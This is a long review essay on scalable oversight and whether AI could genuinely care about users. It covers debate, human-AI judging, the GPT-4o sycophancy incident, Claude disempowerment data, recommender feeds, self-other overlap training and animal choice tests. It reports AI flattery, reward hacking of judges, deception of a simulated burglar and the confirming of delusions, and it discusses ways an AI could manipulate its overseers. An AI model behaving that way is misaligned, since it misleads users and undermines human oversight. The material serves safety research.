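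The experiment covered only five pairings, and it can't show how much each condition matters because the two always held or failed together. A wider capability gap would probably affect them differently. A far more capable critic would easily know more than the judge, but the judge would find it harder to test what the critic said. A doctor can check an objection based on a blood test, but if the objection rests on biochemistry that no doctor understands, she can only decide whom to believe.

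### People as judges, and debate in training

The judges in these experiments were AI models, and people may behave differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When they read a single consultant's argument instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

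This supports debate as a method for human overseers, but the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten on questions with two possible answers. When the researchers combined several people's weighted votes, accuracy reached 65.3%. Most of the weaker AI judges gained little from debate, and some seemed to get worse.

People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side used more words, more jargon or faulty logic, or repeated an early claim. On the whole, verdicts moved towards that side whether or not it accused the real culprit. Liu and colleagues kept only debates whose manipulated version had swayed at least one AI judge, so these tactics may have less effect in ordinary debates.

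Some judges may do better with formats that are less adversarial than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes one comparison of debate with a format in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. However, a judge who can only follow what the two AIs agree on depends on at least one of them being honest.

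Training a debater against a judge rewards it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers that were actually correct.

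In early runs, however, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms, and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also limits how much a critic can explain. The researchers think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. The same incentive to exploit the judge makes chatbots flattering, and debate gives it to both sides in the hope that the effects will cancel out.

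In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another AI from misbehaving, for example by hiding a flaw in a program. They estimate that the overseer becomes less likely to succeed as the other AI's lead in capability grows. Overseers did best in the debate game.

One possible remedy is a chain of overseers, in which people supervise a slightly stronger AI, which supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on. The chain fails if any link fails, so a chain of five links that each work 90% of the time would work only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated how long such a chain should be but did not build one. Their estimates for wide gaps in capability come from curves fitted to the game results.

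### Combining human and AI judgement

Even if people are no better than an AI at a task, they may make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception by an AI and recognising unsafe plans. Groups of three people got 62.5% of the questions right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. If someone could always tell which of them to trust, accuracy would be 78.0%.

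Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to choose between the two answers. They tried 260 methods, mostly based on how confident the model was, and on average these did 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the source that was better overall.

More worryingly, AI help made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When people saw Sonnet's three best answers with reasons for each, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, but rose on the questions it got right. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts and left the uncertain ones to people, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed under either method, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the problem.

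The assisted and unassisted groups were not properly randomised, so other differences between them could explain part of this result. But it resembles what happened with gpt-oss-20B, which stopped doing its own checks once it had a critic's output to use. Overseers who rely on AI to help them judge other AI systems may gradually lose the independence that made them useful.

### Whether people are the source of their own values

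In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post on LessWrong, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will always have an advantage over AI on the subject of human values, about which humans are "definitionally more accurate". They say these values keep evolving, so an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

A reader agreed that information about human values has to come from humans, but didn't think this made people accurate. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on how someone words an argument or which books they happen to have read, so it isn't clear what accuracy would mean. Some would call our snap judgements errors, but a person might consider theirs an important part of who they are. The reader wanted an AI to learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency and disagreement,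 instead of trying to make people more accurate.

The reader even questioned whether people need to take part. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict the committee's decisions. If the predictions are accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Not meeting might even be safer, because an AI can manipulate a real committee.

Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the AI had learned the right account of human values and that its predictions were accurate. They thought this would require some form of human input, which could include expert judgement, negotiation and long reflection as well as ratings of single answers. They also warned that an AI that understood people's values perfectly could still learn to deceive them.

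Their question is hard to answer without involving real people. Using a predicted committee also doesn't prevent manipulation. If the AI can test a thousand versions of a proposal on its prediction, it can find the wording that the committee would approve, and the real members would never know about the other 999.

The reader is right, though, that someone can be the source of the evidence and still misjudge it. Marta knows better than anyone that she now prefers the radio, but she could still be wrong about whether her assistant has treated her well. If her present answer were correct by definition, an assistant could change what counts as correct by changing her answer, and it could never wrong her without her noticing.

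### Errors of fact and changes in the standard

A person's judgment of an outcome depends on what they believe has happened and what they want. Alice could approve of her treatment because she doesn't know it is damaging her kidneys. A critic, a second doctor or a better test could correct this factual error, because the state of her kidneys doesn't depend on her opinion.

Marta may have no false beliefs. If something has gone wrong, it is that her assistant has changed the standard she is applying. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the right answer would change if the judge came to want something else. It wouldn't for Alice's kidneys or the Riemann hypothesis, but it might for whether Marta should go back to the cello.

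The experiments on debate and on combining judgements deal almost entirely with factual errors. Researchers need an answer key to measure a judge's accuracy, so they choose questions that have one. Their results give some reason to hope that people can supervise a more capable AI on such questions. Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested whether debate also helps when a computer can't check the answer. There may be no answer key in Marta's case.

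Better checking could still help her indirectly, since many facts bear on what she wants. A critic could go through the assistant's messages and show her how often it praised the radio and how rarely it mentioned her lessons. She might be furious, which would be a useful correction. But her reaction depends on her current preferences, and the assistant may have changed those so that she doesn't mind. Consulting more people would average out their individual quirks, but not a change the assistant had made in all of them.

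Marta could make her question easier to check by fixing the standard in advance, as the mathematicians did with Mathlib's statement. She could write down in January that she wants to play a particular piece by December, and anyone could then listen to check whether she can. This works well for short, definite goals. Over a lifetime, a fixed goal would lock her into what she wanted when she wrote it. Replacing it with her idealised preferences would bring back the earlier problem, because nobody can check what those are.

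Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what to do once AIs are working on open-ended problems where people can't check the results effectively. It proposes that people hand over almost all of the technical and strategic work but keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. This leaves people with the questions that have no known correct answer to check against. The plan also depends on the AIs not changing the values people use to make those decisions, and people could not rely on their later satisfaction to judge whether the AIs had done so.

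## Observations of systems in public use

AI companies already use people's satisfaction to help decide which version of a chatbot to release. In April 2025 this went wrong at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

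OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and the ratings may be only part of the cause.

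An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in the mixture could have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

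Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

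This supports the laboratory finding that training on approval can make a model worse in ways its users don't report. The trial compared users of the new version with users of the old one, but OpenAI has described only how much people liked and used the model, not whether the flattery changed what anyone did or wanted. The failure was also easy to recognise once millions of people had the model. An entrepreneur may believe a chatbot that calls his idea brilliant, but he will probably become suspicious when he hears that it tells everyone the same. If an AI gave bad advice that nobody could tell from good advice, users would not discover the problem by comparing its answers.

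### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users liked the model.

In August 2025, OpenAI announced further changes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. When people asked questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, it would help them think the question through instead of answering for them. OpenAI said it cared less about how much time people spent in the product than about whether they had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they came back, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

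Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate rating, because it can detect flattery that people come to regret. It would not detect what happened to Marta, who is still happy with her radio years later. Counting how often people return has the same weakness. In the mathematical model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the probability that someone uses their assistant is

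P(use) = exp(−γ · d²)

where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ is how strongly a mismatch puts the person off. If the assistant and the person drift together, d stays small and the person keeps using it, even if both have lost touch with the person's circumstances. The model's creators call this a "trust trap". They assumed this formula and did not estimate it from data, but it shows how loyal use could continue after an assistant has stopped being useful.

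For its next main model, OpenAI used a standard that did not depend on users' approval. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052. Some improvement was likely because OpenAI had trained for this directly, so the results from early trials with real users are more convincing. In those trials, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. For an update that October, OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

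OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This version was different from the one withdrawn in April, but it was also known for sycophantic answers. When OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that is still many people for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

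The GPT-4o users who protested may already have liked warm chatbots, or months of using GPT-4o may have induced that preference. The protests don't show which, because people chose for themselves whether to use GPT-4o and whether to complain. OpenAI had to decide how much these users' wishes should count without knowing what had caused them.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how an assistant affects its users' judgement. It analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. It defines values as lasting principles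 rather than passing preferences.

A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. This gives her the potential to disempower the patient, but whether she does depends on whether she acts in what the patient considers their best interests.

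One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A stronger model rated these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential harm and looked for signs that the harm had occurred. This let the researchers study the conversations without reading them. On 50 test conversations, the model's ratings exactly matched a person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The rates are therefore approximate, since an error of one level can turn a mild rating into a moderate one.

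| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Moderate or severe cases | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 7,200 (0.48%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically relies on Claude to decide what is right | 7,883 (0.53%) | none found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 (0.88%) | 0.018% |

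Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, 100 million daily conversations with a chatbot would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

In some conversations, Claude told people that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it wrote people's romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. The people usually asked for this. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliged. Most of these cases therefore differ from the case of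 Marta, whose assistant steered her without being asked.

Some answers are also hard to classify. In one invented conversation from a separate test, a tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks Claude to decide what to do next. One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers counted the first as supporting disempowerment, and a reward model of the kind used to train Claude scored it higher, at 0.84 against −0.14. But the user had asked for a decision, and might be grateful for one a year later. Across 360 such conversations, choosing the answers that this type of model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

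### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Sharma and colleagues also examined a second sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than this average, for all three kinds of disempowerment and consistently across subjects.

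The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. People who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave far fewer positive ratings than average. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. One summary of these cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people who had come to believe something false gave more positive ratings than average. Most still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

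This is the most direct field test so far of whether approval tracks what people would endorse later, but the researchers' category definitions explain part of the result. A conversation counted as actual action distortion only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, so low ratings are unsurprising. Thanking Claude for opening one's eyes could count as a sign of actual reality distortion, and grateful people give high ratings. The ratings for potential harm have the same problem to some extent, because a user who argued with Claude would usually get a lower severity rating and would probably also be less satisfied.

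The study also doesn't follow anyone over time. The users who approved and those who regretted what they had done were mostly different people, so the ratings don't show how many satisfied users later changed their minds. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, and those who did may not be typical. Still, the ratings gave no sign that these conversations were a problem. If users had noticed the problem and disliked it, positive ratings should have been less common than average.

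The study provides the least evidence about whether AI changes what people want. The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion in the main sample, but they counted a case only if the person adopted a value from Claude and later expressed discomfort about it. Someone whose values had changed completely would feel no such discomfort, so this test would miss them. The researchers warn that such a change can go unnoticed for years, as it can in a relationship with another person.

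Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. But it took months, and the researchers could not rule out that different people had started leaving ratings or that users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Every conversation in the study involved Claude, so there is no comparison with similar people who had no AI to ask. Some users might have sent an even worse message without Claude, or found a friend who agreed that the neighbours were spying on them. The capability gap between Claude and humans was also small for most of what was being judged. A sensible friend reading these conversations could have seen that the persecution was imaginary or that the love letter sounded wrong, but that friend could not tell whether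 Alice's treatment plan was safe.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have influenced people for much longer than chatbots have. The usual worry is a feedback loop in which a system shows someone more of what they click on, their taste for it grows, and they click on it even more. A system that maximises real-time reward over a long horizon could also learn to steer people's tastes.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a simulation where users' tastes changed in response to what they saw. Systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period learned to shift those tastes. The researchers then used records of past behaviour to predict how users would change under a new system, and penalised the system for moving them outside a range considered safe, such as the changes that would have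 happened without it. The penalised systems avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. This shows that the incentive to shift tastes can work as the theory predicts and that designers can reduce it. The simulation can't show how much real people's tastes move, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed.

In a field experiment during the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. After three months, these people were spending much less time on the platforms than users who kept their usual feeds, but showed no detectable change in political attitudes.

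In an experiment published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, including their views on the war in Ukraine. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss influence the algorithm has already had.

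This is better evidence of cause and effect than the GPT-4o update or the Claude conversations, because users were randomly assigned their feeds. But it concerns political opinions, which depend partly on beliefs, and the users' party loyalties did not change. It also does not show that the algorithm changed people's opinions because doing so made them easier to please. A feed that promotes whatever gets a reaction could have the same effect by accident. And X's algorithm only selected other people's posts, whereas an assistant can write something new for each person and adjust it to their reply.

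## Comparisons with minds unlike human ones

Preference fulfilment requires caring about someone, whereas a ranking algorithm can change a person's opinions without caring about them. The only clear examples of preference fulfilment come from humans and some other animals. Whether an AI could have the same motive depends partly on how that motive works in humans.

### Kindness and shared machinery

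Nate Soares argues for pessimism in *Niceness is unnatural*, the essay Sotala was answering. He finds it plausible that people model each other with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. Evolution could easily have found this shortcut, since one human brain is a fairly good model of another. If he is right, imagining someone else's burnt hand partly triggers your own response to a burn, which makes the thought painful.

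An AI may have no single mechanism that functions as pain does in humans, and its model of people may be in a different format from its model of itself. It could then predict exactly how much a burn would hurt Marta without the prediction affecting what it did. Soares uses empathy as one example of how a mind with a different design could respond differently to the same training, though he doesn't claim that AIs will definitely lack it.

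Soares's other arguments don't depend on shared machinery. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making it easier to form alliances and win trust. An agent could also win allies and trust by building a reputation for honesty or making its thinking easy for others to inspect, and an AI rewarded for cooperating might learn one of these instead. Even a mind that did adopt other people's goals as its own could differ from us in how far it adopted them, how long its patience lasted and what it counted as cheating. Soares expects a very different mind to settle these details in ways we wouldn't recognise as nice.

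He also worries about what an AI might do when it notices its own inconsistencies. Suppose it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed such a gap might decide to be kind to distant people too, but the AI might resolve it by ceasing to be kind at all.

Sotala replied by pointing to language models and to autistic people who learn explicit models of others. One reader of *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* thought the comparison with autism weakened his case, because an AI would differ from people even more, and if it were also much cleverer than them, it might have no reason to simulate them. Sotala answered that AIs had recently become good at Go, language and art, which people used to think required human intuition, so intuitive social understanding could come next. He had also come to expect AIs to be less alien than he once thought. He argued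 that if one way of building intelligence is easier to find than the rest, evolution and AI researchers may both have found it first.

Later tests support him on prediction. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), three leading models of the time did better than people at recognising misunderstandings, white lies and double bluffs. But the models scored far below people on a questionnaire about *affective empathy*, sharing someone's feelings rather than understanding them. Respondents to such questionnaires describe themselves, so the low scores reveal little about what goes on inside the models.

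The two abilities can also differ in strength within one model. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports that a model prompted to take on an antisocial persona rated its ability to read emotions at 4.27 out of 5, but its motivation to help at only 1.83. These ratings are also self-descriptions, but they fit a comparison made by another of Sotala's readers, who pointed out that most pathological narcissists know perfectly well how others feel and don't care. The autistic people in Sotala's example had the opposite difficulty. They found prediction hard and learned to do it another way, so their example is little help in understanding how a mind that predicts well could learn to care.

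### Byrnes's two problems

Steven Byrnes, who was working on how to give an AI this motive, pointed out that Sotala's argument would work equally well for other goals. An AI that knows people well will also have a clear concept of "not killing everyone", so developers could add a component that makes the AI value that. In both cases, developers would have to work out what the component is and whether it would still work in unfamiliar situations when the AI was trying very hard to achieve its goal.

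Sotala thought a general habit of simulating what others want would be easier to specify than any one concept. He also thought it risky to strengthen a single concept without knowing how it interacts with the rest. For example, an AI that cared intensely about not killing people might decide that letting them die counts as killing, and therefore stop people from doing anything dangerous.

Byrnes then named two unsolved problems. The first is how to identify which of an AI's thoughts are the empathetic simulations that should feel rewarding. Marta's assistant might imagine her being happy when it plans her lessons, when it writes a story about someone like her, and when it works out whether she will notice a mistake. Only the thought it has while planning lessons should motivate it in the way Sotala has in mind. If every thought of a happy Marta were rewarding, the assistant could get its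 reward just by writing the story.

Nobody labels these thoughts in a trained model. Sotala expected the right representation to emerge by itself, as an understanding of grammar does in language models. Byrnes replied that even if we know it is somewhere in the network, we still don't know which reward function would make the AI care about it. He thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, almost certainly represented people's preferences much better than a toddler does. If so, something other than better prediction must make toddlers care.

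Byrnes also described a more direct method of finding the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "human flourishing" and making the AI value it highly. He compared this to hearing the person you most admire say that the moon is wonderful. You might start gazing at the moon, collecting moon cards and volunteering for lunar missions. He found it very hard to predict how a powerful AI would act on such an enthusiasm. He would trust a method based on empathetic simulation slightly more, if anyone could work one out.

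The second problem is to get the AI to handle difficult cases, such as possible brainwashing, as a human would. Suppose Diana is nudged off the couch and Bob is fed conspiracy videos. Both may be glad afterwards, but most people would say that only Bob was brainwashed. They draw this distinction partly because they know, for example, what usually happens to conspiracy theorists and who benefits from the change.

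A language model can probably predict most of these verdicts, since people have written so much about similar cases. The model would have less to learn from if a far more capable AI influenced people in ways nobody had seen or discussed. It would also have to be guided by the verdicts, because an AI whose only goal was to satisfy users could use the same predictions to work out which kinds of influence people would object to.

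### Would learning remove the empathy?

One reader suggested that the core of preference fulfilment might be very simple. An agent would need to have thoughts that feel good or bad, make decisions guided by those feelings, and use the same internal hardware to represent its own papercut and someone else's. Concern for others would then come almost automatically.

Another participant asked why learning wouldn't remove it. Someone who loved being frightened by the film *Alien* may find it less scary each time, however much they want to be scared, because their brain has learned that nothing on the screen can hurt them. Similarly, a brain that expects a reward when a friend eats cake should learn to stop expecting the reward if it never gets any cake.

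The first reader thought people do partly unlearn the response, since they can separate their own feelings from a friend's when they need to. But using the same machinery for both takes less mental effort and usually gives good predictions, so it remains the default. The reader was unsure of this and accepted that the brain might need a special mechanism to keep empathy from being unlearned.

If human empathy survives partly because it takes effort to keep track of whose feelings are whose, a mind more capable than humans that could do this easily might lose its empathy. Developers would then have to find a mechanism that protects empathy, if there is one, or invent a substitute.

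Sotala's tentative proposal avoids some of these difficulties. The AI would first learn to recognise individual people by face and voice, then learn to predict and imitate them, and be rewarded for finding actions they seem to approve of. A reader objected that rewarding signs of approval could more easily teach the AI to maximise the number of human-like beings expressing intense approval. Sotala agreed that this sounded like the familiar problem of rewarding a stand-in for what one wants, but noted that people somehow do come to care about each other's happiness. The reader's objection is stronger now than it was in 2023, because in the experiments with simulated users a chatbot learned to encourage drug use when some users rewarded it for doing so.

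### Self-other overlap

The most direct experimental attempt to build something like shared machinery comes from the company AE Studio. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues trained language models to process situations involving others more like situations involving themselves.

They ran each model on pairs of prompts. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to him. At a chosen layer of the network, they measured the difference between the two patterns of activity:

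D = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i on the prompt about the model, bᵢ is its activity on the prompt about Bob, and n is the number of units. Training adjusted the model to make D smaller and used no examples of honest answers.

In the test, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which of two rooms holds it. Bob asks the model where the object is, and sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers trained five copies of each model and tested each copy on 250 versions of the story. They also tried two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows how often the models deceived Bob.

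| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, before and after | Escape room, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% and 99.7% | 98.8% and 59.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% and 0% | 98.8% and 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% and 0% | 100% and 0.5% |

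These are large effects for about an hour of training, and in the two larger models they carried over to the new stories. The smallest model hardly improved in the treasure hunt. General ability fell slightly in the larger two. All three could still identify where Bob believed an object was when he had seen it somewhere else, so the training had not simply erased the distinction between Bob and the model. The largest model's accuracy on this test did drop from 100% to 95.2%.

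Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method in a simple simulated world, where one agent earned a reward for luring another into a trap. After overlap training, the luring agent behaved more like an agent with no reason to deceive, even though it was still rewarded for luring. Before that training, it had less overlap than an honest agent, and with enough data the researchers could tell the two apart by overlap alone. Such a test would be very useful to an overseer because it doesn't rely on judging the AI's behaviour. But these agents were tiny networks, with two layers of 64 units.

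It isn't clear that greater overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points while the researchers' first measure of overlap, averaged over one type of layer, didn't change. They then measured a different type of layer and found an increase. They compared their method with an instruction to be honest, but not with ordinary training on honest answers or with an unrelated change of the same size to the same layers. The training prompts were also about burglars and rooms, so a model could have learned to give Bob the answer it would give itself without learning anything broader about other people.

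Overlap may not always help an AI fulfil preferences. Helping Bob find the valuables gives him what he wants, though the owner might object. But when Sotala wants his friend to have vanilla ice cream, he has to keep her taste separate from his own, and an AI that blurred the two might give everyone chocolate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a definition of empathy under which you must know that the other person is the source of the feeling you share. Without that awareness it is only *emotional contagion*, as when one crying baby sets off another. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future work could increase the overlap between an AI's representations of its own and its user's preferences, but warn that this would need careful balancing.

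They acknowledge that their stories were simple and that they did not test the method on an AI trained to hide its intentions. They also did not test what happens when an AI can change what Bob wants. A model that treats Bob as it treats itself might be less likely to lie to him but still change his preferences, particularly if it treated changing its own as acceptable.

Training a model to sound empathetic is easier and seems to do less good. In a preliminary experiment in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), reinforcement learning made a small model's answers more empathetic but slightly more sycophantic, and lowered the model's scores for honesty and factual recall. The experiment used only one model and one training run.

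### The aintelope simulations

One of Sotala's readers doubted that preference fulfilment would survive in a very powerful agent, and hoped that the Aintelope project would show where it breaks down. The project's volunteers want to give simple simulated agents a few built-in drives, modelled on animal instincts, and see what social behaviour develops.

By early 2024 the team had built a simulated savanna and run experiments on how agents with several instincts learn. It had not reported testing preference fulfilment or finding a level of capability at which preference fulfilment fails. To find that level, the researchers would need to build an agent that helps another, then make the helper steadily more capable while keeping its drives the same.

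The result would also depend on what the simulation allows. An agent on a savanna can share food, steal it or drive others away. The simulation can produce the failures that worry Sotala's critics only if the researchers also let the agent change what other agents want or hide the results of its own actions. If they do, they have to decide how easily one agent can manipulate another, and that decision may largely determine the result.

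### Asking animals what they want

Animals are a useful test of whether fulfilling others' preferences works when they can't oversee whoever is doing it. Animal-welfare scientists have worked on this problem for decades.

Their simplest method is to offer a choice. In the 1960s, a British government committee recommended against the fine hexagonal wire then used as flooring in some hen cages, because it looked uncomfortable. When the researchers Hughes and Black later let hens choose between floors, the birds preferred the fine wire. The hens' choices showed that the committee's well-meant guess was wrong, even though hens can't describe what they prefer.

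A choice shows which option an animal prefers, but not how strongly. *Consumer-demand* experiments measure this by making the animal work for each option. In a well-known example published in 2001, Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough let 16 mink from fur farms leave their cages for compartments containing such things as a pool of water, a raised platform, toys, a tunnel and a second nest. The researchers added weights of up to 1.25 kg to the doors and recorded how hard the mink would push to enter each compartment.

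Economists describe the strength of demand with *elasticity*:

E = (percentage fall in use) ÷ (percentage rise in price)

If doubling a door's weight (a 100% rise) cuts a mink's daily visits to the pool from 20 to 18, E is 0.1. If it cuts visits to the toys from 20 to 5, E is 0.75. A lower E means the animal values what is behind the door more. By this and other measures, the mink valued the pool most. Being shut out of it for a day raised their levels of the stress hormone cortisol about as much as having no food.

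The mink still missed having water to swim in, although they had grown up in cages without it and farmers had bred mink in captivity for some 70 generations. A farmer could reasonably have assumed otherwise, but the mink had not adapted their preferences to their circumstances, as the women Martha Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had.

### Where choice tests mislead

The same methods can give the wrong answer. When Marian Dawkins offered hens a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run in the 1970s, birds that had always lived in cages at first tended to choose the cage. After a little experience of the run, they came to prefer it. Someone who relied on the first test to satisfy the hens' preferences would have kept them in cages.

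The way researchers make animals work for access matters too. Cooper and Mason found that as doors became heavier, mink made fewer visits but stayed longer each time. Counting visits alone would therefore understate the pool's importance.

Animals also choose things that harm them. In a 1985 experiment, rats with unlimited access to cocaine took so much that 90% of them died within 30 days. A consumer-demand test would have rated cocaine as extremely valuable to them. Such a test could also underrate things that benefit an animal, since no cat would push open a heavy door to get a vaccination.

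Dawkins proposed judging an animal's welfare by whether it is healthy and whether it has what it wants. Health gives the overseer something to check besides the animal's approval, as a blood test would for Alice. But the two criteria can conflict. A cat that goes outdoors may be happier and die younger, and owners disagree about whether happiness or a longer life matters more.

Choice tests work in these experiments because humans can see much more of the situation than the animal can. They know what is behind every door and roughly what it will do to the animal. If an AI were far more capable than people, it would be running the tests. It could learn a great deal about us from what we were willing to work for, including things we would never think to say. But it would also choose which options to offer, and we might never learn what it had left out.

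### The cat and the mouse

Some animals want things that are terrible for other animals. One of Sotala's readers gave the example of a cat, which wants to hunt and seems to enjoy frightening its prey. People who love cats still care about mice, so they look for a compromise.

The reader suggested that, with better technology, we could give cats artificial mice that feel nothing but seem real to any cat. Cats would be delighted, but a cat that could understand what we had done might feel deceived and betrayed. Or we could change cats so that they no longer wanted to cause fear, and they would then be content with a life their ancestors would have hated.

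These solutions match two ways an AI's good behaviour could fail people. The cat would approve of the artificial mice only because it can't see what has happened, and altering the cat is a case of induced preference change. Yet a kind person might seriously consider either solution because the mouse's interests matter too, and most cat owners would probably be quite pleased with the artificial mice.

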